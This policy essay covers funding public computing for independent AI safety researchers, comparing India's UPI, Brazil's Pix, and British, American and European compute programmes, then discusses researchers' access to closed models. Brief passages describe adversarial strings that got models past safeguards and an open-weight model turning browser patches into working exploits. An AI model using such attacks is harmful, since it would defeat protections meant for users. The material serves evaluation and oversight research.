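In August 2026, a parliamentary committee compared the subsidy with an industry estimate of what merchant payments cost. According to Outlook Business, the estimate is based on 1.38 rupees per payment and about 150 billion payments a year, which comes to 207 billion rupees annually. That is twice the original budget of the whole IndiaAI Mission.

The estimate may be too high. A year earlier, economists at the State Bank of India, the country's largest bank, had suggested 40 to 50 billion rupees. Growth in payments cannot explain a gap that wide, so the two figures probably measure different things. Banks and payment companies also have a reason to give a high figure, because they would receive any fee. But even on the lower estimate, the current subsidy would cover at most half the cost.

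According to Free Press Journal, the committee put the share at about 11% and warned that the shortage could reduce spending on cybersecurity and fraud prevention. Policy Circle's *UPI MDR debate shifts from users to large merchants* argues that the subsidy made sense while the government was persuading people to give up cash, but that UPI now needs funding that doesn't depend indefinitely on the national budget. The argument is reasonable, though UPI has kept growing for six years with the funding it has.

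### The attempt to bring back the fee

According to Outlook Business, the finance ministry told the committee in July 2026 that it was considering either restoring the fee for some large payments or merchants, or phasing out the subsidy over several years. Parliament then changed the law to allow a fee. News On AIR's *UPI Payments to Remain Free for Consumers* (2026) reports that the ministry promised customers would still pay nothing and described the change as a way to secure UPI's long-term future.

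NPCI announced the details on 15 September. Shops would pay 0.4% on most payments above 2,000 rupees, capped at 300 rupees. Railways, phone companies, insurers and fuel sellers would pay a flat 5 rupees, and the rate for investments would be 0.02%.

If Alice bought a laptop for 50,000 rupees, the shop would pay a fee of 200 rupees. Under the split described in The Pioneer's *No MDR hike on UPI fee from October 15* (2026), Alice's bank would get 80 rupees, the payment gateway 60, her payment app 40 and the bank that connects the app 20. The biggest apps would therefore earn the most, even though smaller ones need the money more.

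Mondal (2026) reports in *The art and science behind UPI transaction fee* that the government expected the fee to affect less than 4% of payments by number but 20% by value. UPI carries about 315 trillion rupees a year. If the 20% is a share of that total, a fee of 0.4% would raise at most 252 billion rupees, more than the industry's estimate of its costs. The cap and the lower rates would reduce this considerably.

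Opposition politicians called the fee a tax. About 20 trade leaders met the finance minister on 30 September, and two weeks later NPCI postponed the fee until after Diwali, as VCCircle's *India postpones UPI payment fee rollout until after Diwali* (2026) reported. On 10 November, after the festival, merchants were still waiting for a date, according to IANS's *Merchants await clarity on UPI MDR rollout after Diwali* (2026). The fee had not returned by the end of the month.

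A compute service that starts out free could face the same difficulty, but with a different result. India has millions of shopkeepers, and ministers listen to them. Safety researchers are few and have little political weight, so a government short of money would probably not bother to charge them when it could buy fewer GPUs instead.

### Pix and Aadhaar

Brazil's central bank recovers the cost of running Pix from the banks that use it. When Pix began, the central bank charged them one centavo, a hundredth of a real, for every ten payments. At that rate, the record 319.7 million transfers on 6 November 2026 would have brought in about 320,000 reais.

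Banks in Pix pay for their own apps, staff and fraud checks. They generally cannot charge individuals for ordinary payments, but they may charge businesses. Pix therefore doesn't need a yearly subsidy like UPI's. The arrangement works partly because large banks have to join and can earn money from the same customers through other services, such as loans. A cloud company has no similar reason to provide GPUs to academics at a loss, unless it hopes to win them as customers or influence what they study.

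Aadhaar relies more on state funding. The government budgeted about 9.4 billion rupees for UIDAI in 2023–24. UIDAI also charges private companies 0.5 rupees for a yes-or-no identity check, and in 2021 it cut the price of a reply containing the customer's details from 20 rupees to 3. Government departments pay nothing. India's state auditor criticised UIDAI for letting banks and phone companies use the service free until March 2019, against its own rules.

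If each of Aadhaar's roughly 100 million daily checks earned 0.5 rupees, they would bring in about 18 billion rupees a year, nearly twice that budget. Very small charges can pay for an identity or payment system because people use it billions of times. To cover its costs, a compute service would have to charge close to the full market price, which many academics cannot afford.

### Britain's cancelled supercomputer

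In October 2023, Britain's Conservative government chose Edinburgh as the site of the country's first exascale computer, a machine capable of a billion billion calculations a second. Labour won the election the following July. Within weeks, the new government shelved £800 million for the Edinburgh machine and £500 million for expanding the AI Research Resource, saying its predecessor had promised the money without setting it aside. The University of Edinburgh had already spent £31 million preparing a building.

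Isambard-AI and Dawn survived because their money came from an earlier commitment. The government then changed its mind and, in January 2025, accepted a plan to make the AI Research Resource twenty times larger by 2030. In June, it promised up to £750 million for a new national supercomputer in Edinburgh.

Researchers lost about ten months. That is bad but not disastrous for a machine that might run for six years, but it is more than a quarter of a three-year contract. Ministers were looking for savings, and a computer that did not yet exist was easy to cut. There is no sign that they objected to anyone's research.

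### American budgets

*The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) reported the NSF's launch of the NAIRR operations centre on 2 September, and Allen and Taufer put the award at $35 million. An operations centre coordinates resources and helps users, so most of this money probably won't buy GPUs. Even if all of it did, it would pay for 14 million GPU-hours at $2.50 each, and 2,000 GPUs can supply more than that in a year.

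In 2023, a government task force estimated that the full NAIRR, as originally planned, would cost $2.6 billion over six years. The new award is about 1.3% of that.

ACCESS, the older American programme, has a more immediate problem because its award ends in 2027, according to Allen and Taufer. ACCESS handles applications and support but doesn't own the machines, so they would keep running if it closed. Researchers might then have to apply to each computing centre separately, which would be harder for a small non-profit than for a large university.

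The funding outlook for 2027 depends on the type of research. NSF's *FY 2027 Budget Request to Congress* (2026) lists artificial intelligence as one of two "frontier initiatives", alongside quantum information science. In July, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that total federal research funding would fall in 2027 but that $5 billion would go towards AI in science. *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026) describes the aim as promoting AI as a tool for science. A biologist who uses AI to design proteins fits this description better than someone who studies whether AI systems deceive people.

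For 2026, the White House requested $3.9 billion for the NSF, less than half of its previous funding, but Congress appropriated about $8.75 billion. An appropriation doesn't guarantee that researchers receive the money. At the July hearing, lawmakers asked Kratsios about nearly $1 billion in NSF grants that the administration had held up, and he said he didn't know the details.

The administration has also proposed a rule that would let political appointees, instead of expert reviewers, choose which research proposals get federal money. Kratsios said the change would encourage more original ideas and that NSF awards would still depend on merit. Thousands of scientists oppose the rule. If it applied to computing time, an appointee could reject a study of a favoured company's model without finding a scientific fault in the study.

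The NSF is also spreading the cost. In August, it announced $100 million for regional computing hubs that will work with state governments, industry, philanthropists and universities. A hub with several funders is more likely to survive if one withdraws, but it also has to satisfy more of them.

### How Europe splits the bill

The EU pays half the cost of EuroHPC's largest machines, and the host country and its partners pay the rest. JUPITER's purchase and six years of operation cost about €500 million. EuroHPC provided €250 million, and Germany's federal government and the state of North Rhine-Westphalia provided €125 million each.

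No single election can easily cancel a EuroHPC supercomputer, because several governments share its funding. The EU also sets its budget for seven years at a time, so EuroHPC knows roughly what it can spend well beyond the next annual vote. But the current budget ends in 2027, and member states have to agree on the next one. Shared funding also lets each government reserve computing time for its own priorities, so a safety researcher might need to persuade more than one set of officials.

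### The cost of 2,000 GPUs

On the low estimate, independent safety researchers could use about 2,000 GPUs. If a service bought H100s in servers of eight, at about $300,000 per server, the 250 servers would cost $75 million. Storage and fast links between the servers would cost another $15 million.

The servers would draw about 2.5 megawatts, plus 30% for cooling. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, electricity would cost $2.9 million a year. The budget below also assumes rented space at $180 per kilowatt a month, 15 staff at $200,000 each, and repairs at 5% of the purchase price. It spreads the cost of the chips over their useful life, and the service would have to save that amount each year to replace them.

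| Yearly cost, in millions of dollars | Chips last six years | Chips last three years |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, storage and links | 15.0 | 30.0 |
| Electricity | 2.9 | 2.9 |
| Space | 5.4 | 5.4 |
| Staff | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Repairs | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| **Total** | **30.8** | **45.8** |
| Cost per GPU-hour at full use | $1.76 | $2.61 |
| Cost per GPU-hour at half use | $3.52 | $5.23 |

Halving the life of the chips raises the yearly cost by almost half, and nobody knows how long they will last. Large cloud companies have mostly assumed that their servers last five or six years, but in 2025 Amazon cut its assumption for some of them from six years to five because AI hardware was improving quickly. The investor Michael Burry argues that two or three years is more realistic for AI chips.

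The service could replace a third of its GPUs every two years, for about $30 million each time, and keep the oldest ones for small safety experiments, which they can still handle. It would always have several hundred recent chips for larger experiments and never have to ask for $90 million at once.

Renting may be cheaper at first. Renting 2,000 GPUs at $2.50 per GPU-hour would cost $43.8 million a year if researchers used them all the time, and $21.9 million if they used them half the time. Owning them costs less than renting only if the chips last six years and researchers use at least 70% of the available hours. If the chips last three years, renting is cheaper even at full use. India has struggled to keep even half of the GPUs in its pool busy, so a new service should be cautious about buying 2,000 before it knows how many researchers will use it.

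Sharing a large public machine could be cheaper still. A 2,000-chip share of JUPITER's total cost would be about €7 million a year, roughly a quarter of the six-year estimate in the table. That figure may be a little low, because the host research centre may cover some costs from other budgets. But JUPITER's operators bought about 24,000 chips at once, and a buyer on that scale can negotiate a much better price. A government that already plans to buy a national AI machine could enlarge it slightly and reserve the extra capacity for safety research.

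### Ways to raise the money

The simplest route is annual appropriation, in which legislators vote on the funding each year. About $31 million a year is a small sum for a rich country, and the vote gives taxpayers some control. But a minister who dislikes a finding can cut the next year's budget and present the cut as a saving, without mentioning the research. Davies and Vipra recommend that governments set long-term targets and funding for public compute, stay flexible about how to meet those targets, and insulate their plans from industry lobbying.

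An endowment would protect the service much better. The service would invest the money and spend only the returns. If it could safely spend 4% of the endowment a year, it would need $770 million to cover annual costs of $30.8 million, or more than $1.1 billion if the chips lasted only three years. Few governments would set aside that much for such a small field. An AI company or one of its rich shareholders might, but the donor could attach conditions or choose the trustees. If the gift came as shares in the company, the endowment would lose value whenever the service's researchers published something that hurt the share price.

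A levy would require developers to pay, instead of leaving them to choose whether to give. In Britain, betting companies used to fund research on gambling addiction through voluntary donations, which critics argued gave them too much influence. Since April 2025, the companies have had to pay a levy, and a fifth of the money goes to research through the national funding agency. A 0.1% levy on $31 billion of AI revenue would raise $31 million.

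The levy's weakness is that the industry would keep lobbying over the rate. India's merchants got a 0.4% fee delayed within a month of its announcement, and AI companies have much more money to spend on lawyers and lobbyists. A service that depended on the levy would also have a financial interest in the industry's growth. Drug regulators have a similar problem, because pharmaceutical companies' fees fund much of their work.

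The last route is to buy GPU time years in advance, as India plans to do for five years in its latest bidding round. If the government commits all the money when it signs the contract, a new minister cannot easily take it back. Five years of 2,000 GPUs at $2.50 an hour each would cost $219 million, before any discount for the long commitment. But the government could lock in a high price. In 2023, some customers paid as much as $8 an hour for an H100, and the same contract at that price would have cost $701 million. The supplier would also control the machines throughout, which matters if it builds its own AI models.

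| Route | What 2,000 GPUs would take | Main risk to independence |
|---|---|---|
| Annual appropriation | About $31 million a year | Ministers cut the budget after an unwelcome finding |
| Endowment | $770 million at the start | The donor sets conditions, or the fund holds AI shares |
| Levy on developers | 0.1% of $31 billion in revenue | Companies lobby over the rate, and the service benefits when they grow |
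| Long-term purchase | Up to $219 million for five years | One supplier controls the machines until the contract ends |

Buying compute on long-term contracts is the best way to begin, because the service would not have to guess how long chips last or hire engineers to run them. To limit the risk of overpaying, it could sign several smaller contracts that end in different years and allow it to swap old chips for new ones. At least one contract should run past the next election.

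A levy would be a better long-term source of money than annual votes, provided the tax authority collected it and an independent board spent it. Legislators could set the rate for five years at a time, so that companies had fewer chances to bargain over it. Until a levy exists, the service will depend on ordinary budgets. The government should give at least two years' notice before ending its support, so that a team in the middle of a long project could finish its experiments and publish them.

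## What use is computing power without access to the models?

Even a well-funded service could leave researchers with plenty of GPUs but no way to examine the most capable AI systems, which are closed models that outsiders can only query.

### What GPUs alone make possible

With an open-weight model, GPUs are enough for interpretability research and fine-tuning. Alice also keeps her copy of the model, so another group can repeat her experiment on it five years later. With enough GPUs, she can train new models, as O'Brien et al. and Geodesic did, to find out how particular training data affect their behaviour. Developers of closed models seldom reveal their training data.

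But open-weight models are weaker than the best closed ones. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many benchmarks into one capability index. In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models were four months behind the best closed models on average. The difference was 8 points, about the same as between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Individual scores are quite uncertain. Kimi K2.6, a Chinese open-weight model, scored 152, with a range of 148 to 159. The range for GPT-5.5 Pro, released three days later, is 156 to 167.

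The gap seems to be wider for hacking. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put it at six to seven months in October 2026. AISI had estimated four to seven months in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). The measured gap also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?*, a forum post that draws on 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public benchmarks and eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can train a model to do well on questions they have seen, so the private figure may be more accurate, although it comes from only eight benchmarks.

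All these estimates cover only models that outsiders can test, and some models are never released. If a company uses a model internally for three months before releasing it, its real lead is longer than estimated.

### Which findings carry over to closed models

Findings about how training shapes a model are among the most likely to carry over from open models to closed ones, because developers build both in much the same way. A developer of closed models therefore has good reason to filter dangerous biology out of its training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did. It should still check the result, since a much larger model might work out some of the missing knowledge from ordinary science.

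Attacks carry over less predictably from open models to closed ones. In 2023, Zou and colleagues used open-weight models to find strings of odd characters that made the models obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on GPT-4 for about half of the requests and on Anthropic's Claude 2 for about 2%. An attack that works on an open model is therefore worth trying on a closed one, but researchers still have to test the closed model to find out whether the attack works.

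Of the findings from open-weight models, measurements of how often a model does something are the least likely to hold for closed models. If a researcher finds that an open-weight model deceives its users in 12% of conversations, she has learned almost nothing about the rate for Claude or GPT. Closed services also check requests and replies with filters that are separate from the model, and she cannot study those filters by running an open-weight model. She also cannot find a dangerous ability in an open-weight model if only the strongest closed models have it.

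Testing closed models also gives evaluators a chance to warn about the dangers of open models months in advance. If a closed model can help an amateur attack a hospital's computers today, an open-weight model may be able to do so in four to seven months, and anyone will be able to remove its safeguards. Epoch reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, had turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update, at a cost of roughly $1,000 per attack.

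### Obstacles to studying closed models

In March 2024, twenty-three researchers described their difficulties with closed models in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024). They reported that the leading companies' terms of service prohibited many ordinary safety tests, such as trying to get past a model's safeguards. A company could sue a researcher who ran them or close the researcher's account. OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had all suspended accounts during public-interest research.

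One of the co-authors, the artist Reid Southen, had helped show that Midjourney's image generator had what he called a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney suspended his account repeatedly without warning. Suspended users can lose hundreds of dollars in fees, and Midjourney blocked credit cards and e-mail addresses to stop people from opening new accounts.

Longpre and colleagues relied partly on informal conversations with other researchers, and they acknowledged that this sample left out people who were too worried to start research. They also found that OpenAI often enforced its rules loosely. The evidence is therefore more useful for understanding how researchers adapt than for estimating how often companies punish them. Some researchers chose milder topics or shared their findings only with close contacts.

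Even with permission to study a model, researchers have to pay for each query, and the developer may withdraw the model halfway through a study. They also often can't tell whether a closed model refused a request or a separate filter blocked it.

Evaluators whom developers invite to test models before release also face limits. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) report in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that AISI and Apollo Research, a non-profit evaluator, had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. The paper distinguishes three levels of access to a model. With "black-box" access, an evaluator sees only the outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. "Grey-box" access adds some internal information, such as the probability the model gives to each possible next word. "White-box" access covers all the internal values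 and allows fine-tuning.

Deeper access can make a test more accurate without more GPUs. Word probabilities let an evaluator measure a model's tendencies with fewer repeated runs. A version of the model that never refuses helps an evaluator distinguish inability from refusal. Developers can supply that version even to evaluators with only black-box access.

| Task | Open-weight model on public GPUs | Closed model with an ordinary account | Closed model with white-box access |
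|---|---|---|---|
| Read the model's internal values | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fine-tune the model | Yes | Sometimes, through the developer's service | Yes |
| Repeat the test years later | Yes | Only if the developer keeps the model running | Only if the developer keeps the model running |
| Study the strongest models | No | Yes, after release | Yes, and possibly before release |

### A safe harbour for researchers

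A safe harbour is a promise not to punish people who follow agreed rules. Software companies often make this promise to outsiders who look for security flaws. Longpre and colleagues proposed extending it to research on any unwanted behaviour in an AI model, with separate protections against lawsuits and against losing an account.

On the legal side, a company would promise not to sue researchers under American laws against hacking or bypassing copy protection. It would also waive any terms of service that forbid the research. On the technical side, it would try not to penalise researchers' accounts. It would offer an independently reviewed access programme, hear appeals and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake. It could not use possible harm to its business as a reason to restrict a study.

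Researchers would have to stay within the systems the company had opened to testing, avoid harming users and leave other people's data alone. They would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. Anyone who broke these rules would lose the protection.

The proposal depends on who decides whether a researcher acted in good faith. In 2024, Meta and Anthropic reserved that decision for themselves in their promises to security researchers. Longpre and colleagues wanted to end this, because a company could withdraw its promise from a researcher who had embarrassed it. Even their version would cover only lawsuits by the company, so a researcher who got a model to produce illegal images could still face prosecution.

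Companies also need a way to tell researchers from criminals who send the same requests. Longpre and colleagues suggested that universities or NAIRR could vet applicants and give them access through an account for which the institution would be responsible. The University of Michigan already plays a similar role for researchers who use Meta's social media data. A compute programme has to check its applicants anyway, so one check could cover access to both GPUs and models. However, a company could agree to work only with institutions that rarely criticise it.

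More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting the idea, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) cited it to argue for outside evaluation. Developers have moved more slowly. OpenAI widened its existing safe harbour to include academic safety research after reading a draft of the proposal, though the limits remained unclear. Several of the same researchers concluded in Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025) that no major developer offered comprehensive protection.

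In January 2026, HackerOne, a company that connects businesses with security researchers, launched a standard safe harbour for AI research (HackerOne, 2026). Companies that adopt it promise not to take legal action against researchers who test their AI systems in good faith, and to support them if someone else does. Adoption is voluntary, and CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research* named no leading AI developer among the adopters at the launch.

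OpenAI and Anthropic had narrower arrangements. OpenAI selected outside testers and assigned their projects, and some testers worked as little as five to ten hours a year. Anthropic's disclosure policy protected people who looked for security flaws, provided they did no more than necessary to prove a flaw existed. Anthropic supported their right to publish but asked to coordinate the timing. A study of how often a model deceives its users does not fit easily into such a policy.

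Companies can go further without a new law. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) points out that they could publish explicit permission for testing and promise not to retaliate. The slow progress since 2024 suggests that many see little benefit in doing so.

### Models on a public machine

A safe harbour protects people who query a model but does not let them look inside it. In 2022, when the American government was still designing NAIRR, Anderljung, Heim and Shevlane proposed in *Compute Funds and Pre-trained Models* that NAIRR host large models and let researchers study their inner workings through a controlled interface, known as an API, without downloading them. The Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research organisation, published the proposal as the authors' own view.

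Researchers could fine-tune the models and examine their internal workings through the interface. They could use their computing grants for these experiments, including experiments on models that a company hosted itself. Most models would be easy to access, but researchers would need special permission for those that criminals could most easily misuse. The operator would also watch for suspicious activity.

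The three authors estimated that a published study of anti-Muslim bias in GPT-3 had needed less than $100 of computing. NAIRR could have given every American doctoral student in AI five times that amount for about $9.5 million, the estimated cost of training one large model at the time. Long tests of AI agents have since made some research far more expensive.

A service much like this already exists for open-weight models. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), led by Northeastern University in Boston, received $9 million from the National Science Foundation and uses GPUs at a supercomputing centre in Illinois. Alice can use NNsight, a free software library, to write an experiment on her laptop that specifies which of the model's internal values to read or change. NDIF runs the model with her changes and sends back the results she asked for.

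NDIF has hosted models as large as Meta's Llama 3.1, which has 405 billion parameters. It takes up 810 gigabytes, so Alice would need eleven 80-gigabyte GPUs to run it herself. Twenty groups running separate copies would use 220 GPUs, but on NDIF they can share one copy.

NDIF's software could in principle work on a closed model, but the developer would have to agree. Anderljung and colleagues expected this to be the hardest part of their plan. They suggested paying companies, appealing to their concern for their reputations, and starting with models from universities. They also suggested that anyone who trains a model on public GPUs should make it available for research. India could attach that condition to its subsidies at little cost, but the condition would not cover models that companies train on their own machines.

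### How Brazil made banks join Pix

From the start, Brazil required institutions with more than 500,000 customer accounts to join Pix and let smaller ones choose. More than 700 institutions offered Pix when it opened in November 2020, most of them voluntarily. Because the biggest banks had to join, a small bank that joined knew its customers could pay most of the country.

Economists at the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, reported that 67% of Brazilian adults had made or received a Pix payment within 15 months of its launch. FedNow, which is optional for banks, grew much more slowly, with about 1,000 of roughly 9,000 American banks and credit unions joining in its first year and a half.

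Compulsion probably explains only part of the difference. Pix was free for individuals, and Brazilians had fewer good alternatives than Americans did. Nobody can say how many people would have used Pix if the largest banks had stayed out.

AI developers can still refuse to take part, because nobody can study GPT's internal workings without OpenAI's consent. They also have less to gain than banks did. A bank that joins Pix gives its customers more people to pay, while a developer that admits evaluators gets useful warnings but also criticism it may not want. Developers are therefore less likely than small banks to join voluntarily once others have.

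### What Europe asks of developers

The European Union has gone furthest towards a comparable duty. Its AI Act places extra obligations on developers of the most capable general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice sets out one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code, but Meta declined to sign it in 2025.

Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the code that deals with severe risks, signatories promise to have qualified outsiders evaluate a model before release. The evaluators should get enough computing power and, where appropriate, access to the model's internal values. The code treats 20 business days as suitable for most tests, several times as long as AISI and Apollo had for Claude Sonnet 4.5. A company can skip the outside evaluation if the model is no riskier than one it has already assessed, or if it searches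 properly and finds nobody qualified.

Signatories promise to give an "adequate number" of independent evaluators free access to a model after its release, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and normally not to delay publication by more than 30 business days. These promises cover much of what Longpre and colleagues asked for, and would also save evaluators the cost of queries. But each company sets its own criteria for choosing evaluators, and the code does not define an "adequate number".

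The Commission itself has stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to evaluate models, restrict their sale and fine developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) lets it demand a model's parameters, source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer stop logging what the Commission's evaluators do.

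These powers may reach models that a company never sells. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns developers not to assume that a model they keep in-house is outside the law. Outside researchers cannot use the powers themselves, however. According to the European Commission's *Article 92*, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, can evaluate a model if it lacks the information to judge whether the developer has obeyed the law, or to investigate a severe risk. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the work, but university researchers have no right to be appointed.

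The AI Office has started cautiously. It sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Requesting information is a much milder step than demanding a model's parameters.

### Could developers have to admit evaluators?

Some opponents in Europe wanted outside evaluation to stay optional. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, an unsigned paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, argued that the AI Act lets developers choose between internal and external testing. It added that few outsiders could assess severe risks well, and that parts of the draft would expose trade secrets. The final code kept outside evaluation, but signing the code is voluntary, so a developer can still argue that the law does not require such evaluation.

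The shortage of evaluators is a serious objection, though a rough calculation suggests a duty could still work. The code's drafters assumed it would apply to 5 to 15 companies. If 15 companies each released four major models a year and admitted three teams to each for 20 business days, the evaluations would keep about 15 teams busy all year. Experts from 19 organisations attended an AI Office workshop in July on the standards evaluators should meet, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Not all of these organisations could evaluate models full-time, so the first evaluations might have to focus on the models with the largest jumps in ability.

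Security is a stronger objection to some kinds of access than to others. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that word probabilities can reveal details of a model's design, and that a dishonest evaluator could use a version without safeguards to plan a cyberattack. Someone who tests several companies' models might also carry ideas from one company to another. Theft of a model's parameters would do the most damage, because the developer could never get them back.

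Evaluators can do most of their work without having a copy of a model's parameters. A developer can let them examine the model's internal values through a restricted interface, give them temporary accounts and keep the most sensitive documents in a supervised room. Charnock and colleagues note that other industries routinely use such precautions. Security is therefore a good reason to withhold the parameters, but it does little to justify giving evaluators only a few days of access.

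The duty to provide access could have a size threshold, as Pix does. The AI Act presumes that a model poses severe risks if its training took more than 10^25 calculations. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 took about 6.6 times that number and Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, a little over half of it. Leaving out Kimi would matter little for access, since anyone can download it. But the code's drafters cite estimates that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years, and they want the Commission to keep the rules focused on the most capable ones.

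A workable duty would also have to stop developers from picking only friendly evaluators. The AI Office is developing a system to score evaluators on their qualifications and independence. If it published a list of those who passed, developers could be required to admit a fixed number of them, chosen by the AI Office, for each major model. When the Commission appoints experts itself, it already considers their contracts with any AI developer over at least the previous 12 months. A strict version of that test would exclude many experienced evaluators, because developers are their main customers.

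Alice would struggle to get on such a list by herself. Under the code, evaluators should have experience of testing models and proper information security, which one person with a laptop can rarely provide. She could join a university team that has both, or keep working on open-weight models with GPUs from the public service.
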